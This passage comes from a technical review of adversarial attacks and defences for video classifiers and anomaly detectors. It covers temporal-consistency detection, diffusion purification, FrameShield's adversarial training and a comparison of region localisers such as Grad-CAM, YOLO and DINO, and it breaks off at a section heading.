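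Xiao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knows the detector. The attacker optimises the current frame so that the model gives the wrong output for it and all its pseudo-frames, averaging over 30 random disturbances of the flow. The detection rate barely changed. However, in the published objective the attacker optimises only the current frame and can influence the pseudo-frames only by distorting the flow. Optimising a patch across successive frames, so that it moves with the scene, would be a harder test.

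### Counting frames with odd labels

Jia, Wei and Cao (2019), in *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, use a simpler test. They label each frame separately and count those whose label differs from both neighbours:

E = (1/T) Σ [f(n) ≠ f(n−1) and f(n) ≠ f(n+1)],

where f(n) is the label of frame n and each bracket counts as 1 if true. A video with E below 0.175 passes as clean. Between 0.175 and 0.3, the detector assumes that the attack changed only some frames, and above that, that it changed all of them.

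This test should miss a confined attack that produces the same wrong label throughout. If a patch or fixed border makes the classifier label every frame "billiards", E is zero and the video passes as clean. Confining the perturbation to a small area does not in itself make it easier or harder to detect, because the test uses only the labels.

At the chosen threshold, the detector caught 88% of attacked videos, and 68% of the videos it flagged were attacked (its precision). With equal numbers of clean and attacked videos, it would flag about 41% of the clean ones. Jia and colleagues describe a test set with two attacked videos for every clean one, which would make this false-alarm rate 83%. The true proportion is uncertain, because some of their precision values at lower thresholds are impossible for that mix.

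After detection, the system tries to repair the video. If only some frames seem affected, it rebuilds them from blocks in neighbouring clean frames. Otherwise, it compresses and reconstructs each frame separately. Against an attack on selected frames, rebuilding from neighbours raised accuracy from 31% to 64%. Against an attack on all frames, accuracy was 59% with rebuilding from neighbours and 73% with separate reconstruction.

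Repairing a frame from its neighbours would probably fail against a patch present in every frame, since the neighbours contain the patch too. Jia and colleagues tested no spatially confined attack, and their attacker did not adapt to the detector or the repairs.

### Cleaning the video with a diffusion model

*VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a newer attempt to remove perturbations before classification. It uses a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to recover videos from noise. The method moves an encoded version of the video partway towards noise and then denoises it. It classifies seven results from different stages of denoising and picks the most common label.

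Jiang and colleagues tested only perturbations spread over whole frames, mostly with a bound of 4. They used several adaptive attacks, including BPDA, which calculates gradients as though the cleaning step left the video unchanged, and DiffAttack, which calculates gradients through the diffusion steps in segments to save memory.

On UCF-101 with the Non-local network, VideoPure's accuracy was 96% on clean videos, 94.1% under ordinary PGD and 100% under PGD with BPDA. The last figure did not change when the bound rose to 16. As with Kinfu and Vidal's cleaning network, accuracy above the clean level means that the attack failed to find the worst case. This failure is unsurprising because VideoPure's designers deliberately made the gradients hard to follow.

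Tests with stronger attacks give more believable accuracy figures. Accuracy under DiffAttack ranged from 63.4% to 89.1% across two networks and two datasets. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, accuracy was 73.3% on 30 videos.

VideoPure would probably struggle with a visible patch. Its diffusion model can remove faint adversarial noise because ordinary videos don't contain it, but they do contain stickers, borders and captions, so the model may leave a patch that resembles them. In Kinfu and Vidal's results, video compression also did worse against patches, restoring half the accuracy lost to attacks on salient frames but almost none of the accuracy lost to patches. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) reports that compression and blurring gave limited protection against patches in a related field, robot control from images and language.

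### Defences designed for patches

Image researchers have developed defences that exploit the patch's small area. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes the PatchGuard family, in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. One version masks the features at each possible position in turn and looks for a pattern of changing predictions that reveals a patch.

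In video, the same approach would have to handle moving patches, borders that touch every edge, and attacks spread over several places, such as scrolling comments. None of the video defences tested above uses this approach.

Recent work on video defences has concentrated on dense perturbations. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still described research on video defences as limited, and both their adversarial training and the tests of VideoPure use perturbations of the whole clip. The accuracies under patch and border attacks were measured on 3D convolutional networks, so it is unknown how well a defended video transformer would resist the same attacks.

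## Does training on distorted foreground regions make a video model more robust?

Training on distorted foreground regions appears to make video anomaly detectors more robust, but only alongside adversarial training. FrameShield (Nafez et al., NeurIPS 2025) distorts what looks like the foreground of normal training videos and trains a detector to classify the results as abnormal, while also training it on dense adversarial perturbations. On ShanghaiTech, a dataset of street surveillance videos, FrameShield had an AUROC of 87.1% under attack. This fell to 78.3% with distortions in random regions instead, and to 5.4% without adversarial perturbations in training.

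### Why video-level labels lead to weak training attacks

Marking every abnormal frame by hand is slow, so many detectors train on video-level labels. The usual method, multiple-instance learning (MIL), scores each part of the video and uses the highest score as the video's score, so a video with a fight in one part should score high.

This maximum causes trouble for adversarial training. Write x₁, …, xₖ for the frames, f for the network that scores them, y for the video's label and ℓ for the loss. Nafez and colleagues give the gradient as

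∇ₓ ℓ(max(f(x₁), …, f(xₖ)), y) = ℓ′ · ∇ₓ f(xⱼ),

where xⱼ is the highest-scoring frame and ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to its score. Every other frame has a gradient of zero, so a PGD step changes only one frame. The model becomes robust on frames of that kind, while an attacker at test time can change all of them.

The formula describes a single step. In an abnormal video, the attack lowers the top score, which can make another frame the maximum, so an attack with many steps may perturb several frames. In a normal video, the attack raises the top score, so the same frame tends to keep the highest score.

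To measure the effect, Nafez and colleagues attacked a detector that had no adversarial training, with perturbations bounded at 2 brightness steps. On the abnormal test videos, attacks on the maximum frame score left AUROC at 45% to 51%, while attacking every frame's score reduced it to below 1%. Attacks on three smoother combinations of the scores left it at 39% to 50%. Part of the gap arises because AUROC compares frames, so an attack on the top frame alone can flip the video's label and still leave most frames in the right order.

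The training results are more convincing. A detector trained on attacks through the maximum had a robust AUROC (the AUROC under attack) of 26.1% on TAD, a dataset of traffic videos, and 26.6% on MSAD, a dataset of varied scenes. Training with a guessed label for each part of the video, without distorted regions, raised these figures to 73.2% and 64.2%.

### Guessing the missing labels

FrameShield's first phase produces those guesses with a detector called PromptMIL. The detector splits each video into 16-frame chunks and uses X-CLIP, a network that matches video to text, to turn each chunk into a vector. It compares this vector with the vectors for the words "normal" and "abnormal" and converts the two similarities into an anomaly score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network so that the highest chunk score matches the video's label.

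The trained detector then scores the abnormal training videos again and gives every chunk that scores above 0.5 a pseudo-label of "abnormal". Normal videos don't need pseudo-labels because all their chunks are normal.

Many pseudo-labels are probably wrong. Without an attack, PromptMIL's AUROC on the abnormal test videos is 55.7% for TAD, 67.1% for ShanghaiTech and 68.5% for MSAD (chance is 50%). It should do better on videos it was trained on, but Nafez and colleagues still consider the labels too noisy to use alone.

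They argue that wrong labels are especially harmful in adversarial training. Suppose a chunk shows a real fight but has the label "normal". The attack increases the loss by making the chunk look even more abnormal, and the training step then pushes the model to classify this exaggerated fight as normal.

### Making anomalies with certain labels

The second phase adds examples whose labels are certain by construction. Spatiotemporal Region Distortion (SRD) makes them from normal videos:

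1. Choose a random run of consecutive frames and take the first one.
2. Apply Grad-CAM to that frame using ResNet18, an image classifier trained beforehand, and keep the areas that score above a threshold.
3. Find the largest connected area and fit a rectangle around it, with some random variation.
4. Inside the rectangle, apply several harsh edits chosen at random from a fixed set.
5. Draw a curved path from the centre of the rectangle in a random direction. In each later frame, paste the region one step further along the path and distort it again.
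6. Label the distorted chunks abnormal.

The detector then trains on normal videos, pseudo-labelled abnormal videos and SRD's pseudo-anomalies together. Before each update, ten steps of PGD search for the perturbation

δ* = argmax Σᵢ BCE(Sᵢ(V + δ), yᵢ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.5/255,

where V is the video, Sᵢ is the anomaly score of chunk i, yᵢ is its label and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for two classes. Each chunk has its own term, so the gradient reaches all of them.

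Only SRD's distortion is localised. The PGD perturbation is dense.

The paper's theoretical argument supports a different loss, related to the TRADES method, which penalises a model for changing its prediction when the input is perturbed. However, switching to a TRADES loss lowered robust AUROC by 8.2 to 15.7 points, while raising clean AUROC by 1.6 to 5.0 points.

### Results under attack

The main test uses PGD with 1,000 steps (PGD-1000), at the same bound of half a brightness step. All figures are AUROC in per cent, and the last two columns cover only the abnormal test videos.

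| Dataset | Best earlier detector, attacked | FrameShield, clean | FrameShield, attacked | Abnormal videos, clean | Abnormal videos, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 | 7.3 | 97.1 | 81.3 | 94.3 | 91.3 |
| ShanghaiTech | 11.2 | 89.5 | 87.1 | 62.3 | 61.9 |
| TAD | 9.5 | 85.1 | 77.2 | 50.9 | 30.0 |
| UCF-Crime | 11.8 | 80.2 | 78.7 | 60.1 | 53.4 |
| MSAD | 12.1 | 78.9 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 60.2 |

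The earlier detectors in this table were not adversarially trained. When Nafez and colleagues adversarially trained four of them, robust AUROC rose to only 14–23%. Two of the four keep their feature extractor frozen, so training cannot fix the part the attack exploits. In the other two, gradients still pass through a maximum during training.

Adversarial training makes FrameShield more robust but worse on clean videos. Without adversarial perturbations in training, its clean AUROC is 1.5 points higher on UCSD Ped2 and 7.4 to 8.3 points higher on the other datasets, but its AUROC under attack is below 10% on all of them. Training on distorted regions alone therefore provides almost no protection.

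At least one attack in the paper is stronger than PGD-1000. The lowest AUROC under AutoAttack or A³, another automated attack, was 73.1% on TAD, 71.5% on UCF-Crime and 73.6% on MSAD. These figures are a modest 2.6 to 7.2 points below the main results, which makes it less likely that FrameShield resists PGD merely by masking its gradients.

### Whole videos or moments within them?

A high AUROC over a full test set is weak evidence that a detector finds the abnormal moment in a video. *Look Inside Each Video* (Song and Lee, 2026) splits the frame pairs that AUROC compares into pairs from the same video and pairs from different videos. On the 199 test videos of ShanghaiTech, only 0.14% of the pairs come from the same video. Going from random to perfect ranking within every video would therefore add at most 0.07 percentage points to the AUROC if the other comparisons stayed the same. A classifier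 that gave every frame of a video the same score reached an AUROC of 97.18%.

FrameShield's 87.1% on this dataset therefore shows mainly that abnormal videos still score above normal ones under attack. Evaluating it on abnormal videos alone is a harder test, and the results vary by dataset. On ShanghaiTech, the attack barely changes the AUROC, but the AUROC is only 62% before the attack. On TAD, the detector is at chance before the attack and usually ranks normal frames above abnormal ones afterwards.

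The two measures can move in opposite directions. On ShanghaiTech, lowering FrameShield's pseudo-label threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raised robust AUROC over the full test set from 87.1% to 89.3%, but cut it from 61.9% to 21.7% on abnormal videos. Anyone tuning on the full-set figure would have chosen the 0.3 threshold, at which the detector under attack usually ranks normal frames in abnormal videos as more anomalous than the abnormal ones.

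Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, found a related problem in UCF-Crime, a large collection of surveillance videos. Every detector they examined scored normal videos differently depending on recording properties such as resolution and colour encoding. A perturbation of half a brightness step hardly alters these properties, so an adversarially trained detector could rely on them and keep a high overall AUROC. Nobody has checked whether FrameShield does this.

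### Does the location of the distortion matter?

Nafez and colleagues trained versions without pseudo-anomalies, without pseudo-labels, and with SRD's rectangle placed at random. Each cell below gives robust AUROC on the full test set, then on abnormal videos alone. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Training examples | TAD | ShanghaiTech | UCF-Crime | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
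| Pseudo-labels only | 73.2 / 7.1 | – | 71.3 / 15.4 | 64.2 / 21.7 |
| Pseudo-anomalies only | 70.3 / 18.7 | – | 68.2 / 39.4 | 62.0 / 49.7 |
| Both, random region | 66.2 / 19.8 | 78.3 / 47.5 | – | 65.9 / 47.1 |
| Both, Grad-CAM region | 77.2 / 30.0 | 87.1 / 61.9 | 78.7 / 53.4 | 76.2 / 60.2 |

Adding pseudo-anomalies to the pseudo-labels raises robust AUROC by 4.0 to 12.0 points over the full test sets and by 22.9 to 38.5 points on abnormal videos. It also lowers clean AUROC by 1.7 to 3.1 points. The larger gain on abnormal videos fits the explanation about wrong labels, since only those videos have chunks whose labels must be guessed.

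The version that distorts a random region serves as a control, which most of the attack studies lack. Distorting a random region instead of the Grad-CAM region lowers robust AUROC by 11.0 points on TAD, 8.8 on ShanghaiTech and 10.3 on MSAD. FrameShield's result on TAD had a standard deviation of 1.4 points over five training runs, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

On the full test sets, nearly all of the benefit depends on which regions are distorted. Distorting random regions was worse than using no pseudo-anomalies on TAD and added only 1.7 points on MSAD. On abnormal videos alone, distorting random regions still gave more than half of the improvement (12.7 of 22.9 points on TAD and 25.4 of 38.5 on MSAD).

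One plausible reason is that a random rectangle in traffic footage often lands on empty road or sky. Training the detector to treat distortion there as an accident teaches it a cue that is absent from real accidents. A distorted car looks strange, but cars do appear in real accidents.

The location of the distortion also affects detection when there is no attack. Replacing Grad-CAM regions with random ones lowered clean AUROC by 4.1 points on TAD and by 5.3 on the other two datasets, about a third to three-fifths of the drop under attack. The Grad-CAM region seems to produce better training examples in general, which explains part of the gain in robustness.

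Nafez and colleagues do not say whether the random rectangles in the control were the same size as the Grad-CAM ones. If they were usually smaller, size could account for some of the difference. Nafez and colleagues acknowledge that the Grad-CAM regions can include background clutter or miss parts of objects. Replacing Grad-CAM with an object detector or attention map mattered much less than replacing it with a random region, and keeping the distorted region stationary was more damaging than placing it at random.

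### A very small perturbation bound

FrameShield's perturbation bound is half a brightness step. Ordinary 8-bit video stores only whole steps, so a video file cannot hold such a perturbation exactly. An attacker would have to alter the pixel values shortly before they reach the network. In action recognition, *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos* (2020) uses a bound eight times as large, 4 steps, for adversarial training.

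Larger bounds made FrameShield's training unstable. To separate this problem from wrong pseudo-labels, Nafez and colleagues trained on ShanghaiTech with its true frame labels and attacked every version at half a step:

| Training bound (brightness steps) | Clean AUROC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 96.2 | 82.8 |
| 0.5 | 95.4 | 90.1 |
| 1 | 68.1 | 26.1 |
| 2 | 63.4 | 23.9 |

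FrameShield reaches a robust AUROC of 87.1% with guessed labels, three points below the best result with true labels. At least on this dataset, weak supervision lowers robust AUROC only slightly.

Kinfu and Vidal found that action recognition models became more robust when trained with a smaller bound than the test attack used. In this table, however, training at 0.3 steps did worse than training at the test bound of 0.5.

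The collapse above half a step may come from the training schedule rather than the size of the bound. When Nafez and colleagues raised the bound gradually from 0.1 to 2 steps, clean AUROC on ShanghaiTech stayed at 88.1% and robust AUROC at 86.5%. They saw no significant improvement over the fixed bound. But they apparently tested the resulting model only against attacks of half a step, so it is unknown whether it would withstand a stronger attack.

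FrameShield may also be vulnerable to perturbations confined to part of the frame. On ShanghaiTech, its AUROC fell to 70.4% when the perturbation's Euclidean length could be at most 64 brightness steps. This limit is tight, since changing all 2.4 million values in one 16-frame chunk by half a step gives a length of about 776, but it lets the attacker make larger changes to a few pixels. The evidence is tentative because the paper gives two inconsistent accounts of how the model in this test was trained. Nafez and colleagues did not test a patch or a border, the attacks that dense adversarial training handled badly in Lo and Patel's experiments.

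### One group, one task

No independent group appears to have replicated FrameShield. The nearest supporting evidence comes from still images. Nafez (2025), in *PatchGuard*, combined foreground-aware pseudo-anomalies with adversarial training on industrial and medical pictures and reported gains of 53.2% in detecting anomalies and 68.5% in locating them. That work shares members with the FrameShield team, so it is not independent. (The patch defences known as the PatchGuard family are unrelated.)

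FrameShield's headline figures are also inconsistent. The abstract reports an average improvement of 71.0% in overall AUROC, while the introduction gives about 53% overall and 68.5% on anomalous segments. The published results show average gains of about 70 and 49 points over the best earlier detector on each dataset. The introduction's two figures are almost identical to PatchGuard's and may have come from that paper.

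Nafez and colleagues used only half of the UCF-Crime data because of computing limits, with 820 videos for training and 150 for testing. The clean scores they list for two earlier detectors, TEVAD and VadCLIP, match the published scores in Abdulaziz and Bondarev's survey of models, so the clean comparison on this dataset may mix two different test sets.

The method doesn't transfer directly to action recognition. An anomaly detector can label a distorted pedestrian "abnormal", but an action classifier has no correct label for a distorted diver. Training could keep the label "diving", which would teach the classifier to ignore the distortion, or add a class for distorted videos, but neither option has the same purpose as SRD.

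### Confining the training perturbation itself

A more direct use of salient regions would be to confine the adversarial perturbation during training. Image researchers have tried this in two opposite ways and reported success with both.

*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concentrates the perturbation on important pixels. The method, PART, first uses ordinary adversarial training for 20 epochs so that the model's Grad-CAM maps become meaningful. It then keeps the full perturbation bound in the regions these maps highlight and lowers it elsewhere, by default by only one brightness step. On three image datasets, PART improved clean accuracy with little or no loss of robustness.

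Their motivating experiment held the total budget constant. They divided small images into quarters and trained with a bound of 6 steps in one quarter and 12 in the others. Moving the lower bound from the bottom right to the upper left raised clean accuracy from 76.77% to 78.00% and robust accuracy from 46.75% to 47.69%. Location therefore had some effect, but the differences were small, and a fixed quarter of the image is not a salient region.

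Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, instead use a method called SIP-AT, which leaves the salient pixels untouched and perturbs the rest. They reason that ordinary adversarial training stops a model from using fragile but informative details, such as the fine markings that distinguish two bird species. The salient pixels come either from human annotations or from the gradient of an adversarially trained classifier. Redgrave and Czajka report higher clean accuracy and equal or better robustness, with the largest gains against small perturbations.

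These opposite masks may both work because both weaken the training attack. SIP-AT's automatic mask protects the smallest set of pixels that holds half of the total absolute gradient. To first order, attacking only the remaining pixels raises the loss about half as much as the dense attack does, which is the same effect as halving the perturbation bound everywhere. A smaller bound usually raises clean accuracy even without a mask. To show that salience matters, PART and SIP-AT would each have to be compared with a random mask that weakens the attack equally.

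Earlier work on images used salience in other ways. *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) trained classifiers on foreground pixels alone and found that they did well on both natural and adversarial images. It assumed correct masks were available, so its results are an upper bound on what a real localiser could achieve. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used saliency maps to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, after observing that perturbations late in training tend to fall on the regions that distinguish classes.

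No published method appears to confine adversarial perturbations to salient regions of video frames during training. Kinfu and Vidal's mixture of training attacks comes closest, but it uses saliency to choose frames and places its patches at random. *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos* trains on rectangles, borders and scattered pixels, without using saliency to place them. More recent work, such as *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025), uses the frequency content of videos to speed up adversarial training.

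## Does it matter whether a saliency map, an object detector or attention finds the region?

The type of localiser seems to matter little for choosing where to distort training videos. When Nafez and colleagues replaced Grad-CAM in FrameShield with an object detector or an attention map, AUROC under attack changed by at most 4.4 points, whereas a random region lowered it by 8.8 to 11.0 points. No one appears to have run a similar comparison for video attacks. The choice could matter more there, because the localisers detect different things and an attack follows its mask much more closely than FrameShield does.

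### Saliency: what looks unusual

The heuristic attack of Wei and colleagues finds its regions with the spectral-residual method, which Hou and Zhang published in 2007. It uses no classifier, only the statistics of a single frame:

1. Shrink the frame to about 64 pixels across and apply a Fourier transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern has an amplitude A (its strength) and a phase (its position).
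2. Take the logarithm of the amplitudes and subtract a smoothed copy, R = log A − smooth(log A). Most natural images have similar, smooth log-amplitude curves, so R keeps what is peculiar to this frame.
3. Combine R with the original phases, transform back into an image, square the values and blur them.

Bright areas in the result mark things that break the frame's overall pattern. Centre-surround methods work more directly, by comparing the colour or brightness of each patch with its surroundings. The sparse attack of Wang, Sha and Yang scores salience this way.

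Both methods tend to miss the inside of large objects. The side of a plain white van looks like the rest of the van, so the map often marks only its edges. In a dense crowd, the people form the repeating pattern, and a gap between them may stand out more than any person.

### Gradients and Grad-CAM: what affects a label's score

The input gradient measures how much a label's score would change if one pixel changed slightly. It gives a detailed map, but Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) point out in *Grad-CAM* that such maps look nearly identical for different labels. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" also marks the cat.

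Grad-CAM separates the two by working at the last convolutional layer, where the network responds to larger structures such as object parts. Write Aᵏ for the k-th feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly feature k responds at each position, and yᶜ for the score of label c. The method first gives each feature a weight, the average gradient over all Z positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

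It then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative values with zero:

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ).

Suppose there are two features on a 2 × 2 grid. The gradient for feature 2 is −0.5 at every position, and the other values are as follows.

| Position | Feature 1 | Gradient for feature 1 | Feature 2 | Grad-CAM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
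| Bottom left | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are 0.5 and −0.5. The top-left value is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the weighted sums elsewhere are zero or negative, so the map highlights only the top left. But adding one unit of feature 1 would raise the score by 0.8 in the bottom right and by only 0.2 in the top left. The map shows where evidence already exists, so an attacker who uses it to decide where to add more can choose the wrong place.

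ResNet18, which FrameShield uses for Grad-CAM, averages each final feature map over the whole frame before it scores the labels. The gradient at the last convolutional layer is therefore the same at every position, so the Grad-CAM map varies across the frame only with the strength of the features.

Grad-CAM also locates objects imprecisely. Selvaraju and colleagues tested it on ImageNet by keeping the areas above 15% of the map's maximum and drawing a box around the largest connected one, which is close to FrameShield's procedure. The error rate with VGG-16, an image classifier, was 56.51%, including the 30.38% of images that the network misclassified. The box was therefore wrong for about 38% of the correctly classified images, compared with 44% for boxes based on input gradients.

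### Object detectors: what belongs to a known class

*Focused Adversarial Attacks* (Cilloni, Walter and Fleming, 2022) describes two common object detector designs. Detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object, then label or reject each one. Single-shot detectors lay grids of points over the image, score every class at each point, and discard overlapping or low-confidence boxes. YOLO also works in a single pass. Single-shot detectors are faster but, according to the paper, less accurate.

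A detector can only find objects from the classes it was trained on. COCO, a standard training dataset with 80 classes, includes skis and tennis rackets but no bow, so a detector trained on it would return the archer in an archery clip but not the bow. Its boxes also include background, which may fill more than half of the box around a gymnast with outstretched arms. In a crowded frame it returns everyone, and the attacker still has to choose whose box to perturb.

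### DINO attention: what forms a coherent object

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a way to train an image transformer without labels. It uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and gives them different random crops of the same image. The student learns to match the teacher's output, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. The teacher receives only large crops, so when the student receives a small crop, such as one of a dog's ear, it learns to give the same output as the teacher gives for most of the dog.

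The transformer divides the image into patches and adds a class token, an extra unit that gathers information from all of them. As *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) explains, a mask follows from the attention between this token and the patches in the last layer:

aⱼ = q · kⱼ,

where q is the query vector of the class token and kⱼ is the key vector of patch j. Averaging aⱼ over the layer's attention heads and applying a threshold gives the mask. Caron and colleagues found that this attention follows the outlines of objects, even though the network never saw a label or an outline in training.

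Attention maps from other transformers may be much worse. *Teaching Matters* (2022) keeps the patches that hold 60% of the attention and measures their overlap with hand-drawn object masks. MoCo, MAE and BEiT, which are also trained without labels, can match DINO, but CLIP and networks trained with labels do much worse in the later layers. So an attacker who uses the attention map from a video transformer trained on action labels can't assume that it outlines the people in the clip.

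Even DINO's mask may not show what an action classifier relies on, because a trampoline is as coherent an object as the gymnast on it and the mask could cover either. Patch size also limits the mask's detail, since a small, distant pedestrian may occupy only one or two patches.

### Access, cost and behaviour across frames

| Localiser | What it needs | Cost | Across frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral residual, centre-surround | The frame | Simple arithmetic, no network | A separate map for each frame, which can jump to a new bright spot |
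| Input gradients | A classifier's weights | A forward and a backward pass | One backward pass covers a whole clip |
| Grad-CAM | A classifier's weights | A forward and a partial backward pass | Coarse in time on a video network, separate maps on an image network |
| YOLO, Faster R-CNN | The frame and a trained detector | One pass per frame | Boxes can disappear when objects blur, and linking them takes a tracker |
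| DINO attention | The frame and a trained transformer | One pass per frame | A separate map for each frame |

The computing time for finding the region is a minor concern in a black-box attack that needs thousands of queries. On one graphics processor, a small DINO model processes 1,007 images per second with patches of 16 × 16 pixels and 180 with patches of 8 × 8. At those rates, a 16-frame clip takes about 16 milliseconds with the larger patches and 89 with the smaller ones.

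A bigger obstacle is that Grad-CAM needs gradients, which a black-box attacker cannot access. Estimating them would use up the queries that the mask was supposed to save, so the attacker has to run Grad-CAM on a substitute classifier. The resulting map may not match the regions that the attacked model relies on.

Grad-CAM loses detail in time as well as space on a video network. The last convolutional layer of C3D reduces a 16-frame clip to two time steps of 7 × 7 positions, so one map covers eight frames. A sprinter can cross much of the picture in that time, and a mask that covers the whole movement would also cover a lot of background.

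DINO's internal features can help track a region from one frame to the next. *ViTAMINS* (2026) tests this on DAVIS 2017, a video segmentation dataset, by matching each patch to the most similar patches in the preceding frames without further training. The small DINO model's published scores are 60.2 out of 100 for region overlap and 63.4 for outline accuracy, but a reproduction scored only around 40 on both, so the ability to follow objects varies a lot between training runs of the same method. The test doesn't measure how steady the attention maps are, because it uses only the features.

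### The comparison in FrameShield

Nafez and colleagues swapped the localiser in FrameShield and left the rest of the method unchanged. Each cell below gives AUROC on clean videos, AUROC under attack, and AUROC under attack on abnormal videos alone.

| Localiser | TAD | ShanghaiTech | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 85.1 / 77.2 / 30.0 | 89.5 / 87.1 / 61.9 | 78.9 / 76.2 / 60.2 |
| YOLO | 85.7 / 75.2 / 31.2 | 90.3 / 88.4 / 59.8 | 76.8 / 74.3 / 58.9 |
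| "Fast R-CNN" | 82.6 / 73.5 / 26.7 | 87.7 / 84.2 / 59.2 | 74.2 / 71.8 / 60.7 |
| DINO attention | 86.7 / 78.1 / 33.1 | 88.3 / 86.5 / 60.3 | 79.1 / 75.9 / 59.8 |

Nafez and colleagues call the third localiser Fast R-CNN but cite the paper on Faster R-CNN, its successor, so it is unclear which one they used.

No localiser is best on all three datasets. Under attack, DINO leads on TAD, YOLO on ShanghaiTech and Grad-CAM on MSAD, and the gap between best and worst is 4.2 to 4.6 points. Averaged over the datasets, Grad-CAM and DINO are tied at 80.2, followed by YOLO at 79.3 and Fast R-CNN at 76.5. Even Fast R-CNN is 5.9 to 7.3 points above the random region.

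Many of these differences could be noise. Nafez and colleagues report the variation between training runs only for Grad-CAM, the default, whose standard deviation on TAD is 1.4 points. If the other localisers vary as much and each result comes from one run, two results can easily differ by two points by chance. DINO's lead of 0.9 points over Grad-CAM on TAD and YOLO's deficit of 2.0 are too small to show which localiser is better.

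Fast R-CNN's deficit is more likely to be real, since it scores 2.9 to 4.4 points below Grad-CAM on every dataset. Most of the gap is also present on clean videos, where it is 1.8 to 4.7 points, so Fast R-CNN seems to produce slightly worse training examples in general. But its AUROC under attack on the abnormal MSAD videos is the highest of the four.

The best and worst localisers on ShanghaiTech are both object detectors. Both detect known classes, so the general approach cannot explain the difference in their results. The difference may come from the quality of each detector, the typical size of its boxes, or the rule for choosing one box when it finds several. The paper doesn't describe that rule.

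### How much precision could the comparison detect?

Nafez and colleagues conclude that FrameShield's strength comes more from how it distorts and moves the region than from locating it precisely. They also suggest that a dedicated object detector could improve the method, but their own comparison provides little evidence that it would.

The comparison is a weak test of whether precise localisation matters, because FrameShield discards most of the precision. If DINO traces a pedestrian's outline exactly, YOLO draws a tight box and Grad-CAM highlights the torso and legs, FrameShield still turns each region into a randomly varied rectangle. The outline and the box then give almost the same result, and the rougher Grad-CAM region may give a similar one.

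Tracking the pedestrian accurately can't help either, because FrameShield runs the localiser only on the first frame and then moves the region along a random path.

The result therefore supports the narrower conclusion that several localisers are good enough to find an object worth distorting. The datasets probably make this easy. They are mostly surveillance and traffic footage, where the foreground is largely people and vehicles, which standard detectors cover well.

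### Does the result carry over to attacks?

An attack with a fixed mask depends more on where the mask lies, because the effect of a small perturbation is proportional to the mask's share of the absolute gradient. If a detector's box holds 35% of that gradient and a gradient-based mask of the same area holds 50%, an attacker using the box needs a perturbation bound about 1.4 times as large for the same effect. Training on distorted regions doesn't require the region to contain the pixels an action classifier would be sensitive to, because a distorted car looks abnormal either way.

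An attacker with white-box access may not need a separate localiser at all. Cilloni and colleagues attack object detectors by adding up only the confident outputs,

Σ max(0, ŷ − t),

where each ŷ is the score of one class at one location and t is a threshold. Their attack changes the image to lower this sum. Nearly all outputs drop out of it: on one example image, 99.98% of the roughly eight million outputs of RetinaNet, another detector, were at or below 0.05. The heat maps in the paper show the remaining changes concentrated around objects, without any mask on the pixels. They use PGD as a reference attack, so the results show the benefit of ignoring weak outputs but do not rank ways of choosing a region. An action classifier also has far fewer outputs to filter, with 101 labels for UCF-101.

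### An image attack guided by Grad-CAM

In *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020) run Grad-CAM on the attacked image classifier for the correct label and perturb only the highlighted region, with larger weights where the map is stronger. They describe this region as far smaller than the one an object detector would give, but they don't measure any detector's region. Their own figures also make the claim doubtful, because on CIFAR-10 the attack changed 2,333 of the 3,072 values in an image, or 76%.

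The size of the region also affects how to interpret their test of its importance. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell by at most 3% when they blacked out everything except the highlighted region, and by at least 60% when they blacked out the region itself. They conclude that the region is decisive despite being smaller than the rest. But if it covered about three quarters of the image here too, removing any region of that size would probably have caused a large drop. Blacking out a random area of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from location.

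Their attack succeeded on 99.89% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.80% of ImageNet images, slightly more than C&W, a strong whole-image attack. Its total absolute change was over 40% lower than C&W's on both datasets, partly because it changed fewer pixels. The Euclidean length of its perturbation was 18% lower than C&W's on CIFAR-10 but 18% higher on ImageNet. The two attacks also use different loss functions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the region.

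Qian and colleagues also raised the threshold, which shrank the region without affecting the success rate. They take this as confirmation that a few pixels decide the classification. The result shows that the attack can work on a smaller region, but when nearly every attack succeeds, we can't tell from the success rate whether a better region would have allowed a smaller perturbation.

Their transfer results are more relevant to black-box attackers, who have to compute Grad-CAM on a substitute. Perturbations made on a ResNet-18 fooled four other networks on 84% to 90% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 73% to 84% for M-DI²-FGSM, a dense attack designed to transfer. On ImageNet, neither attack was consistently better. Qian and colleagues suggest that different classifiers rely on similar regions, which would make a substitute's map useful, but they don't measure how much the maps overlap.

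### Attention within a video attack

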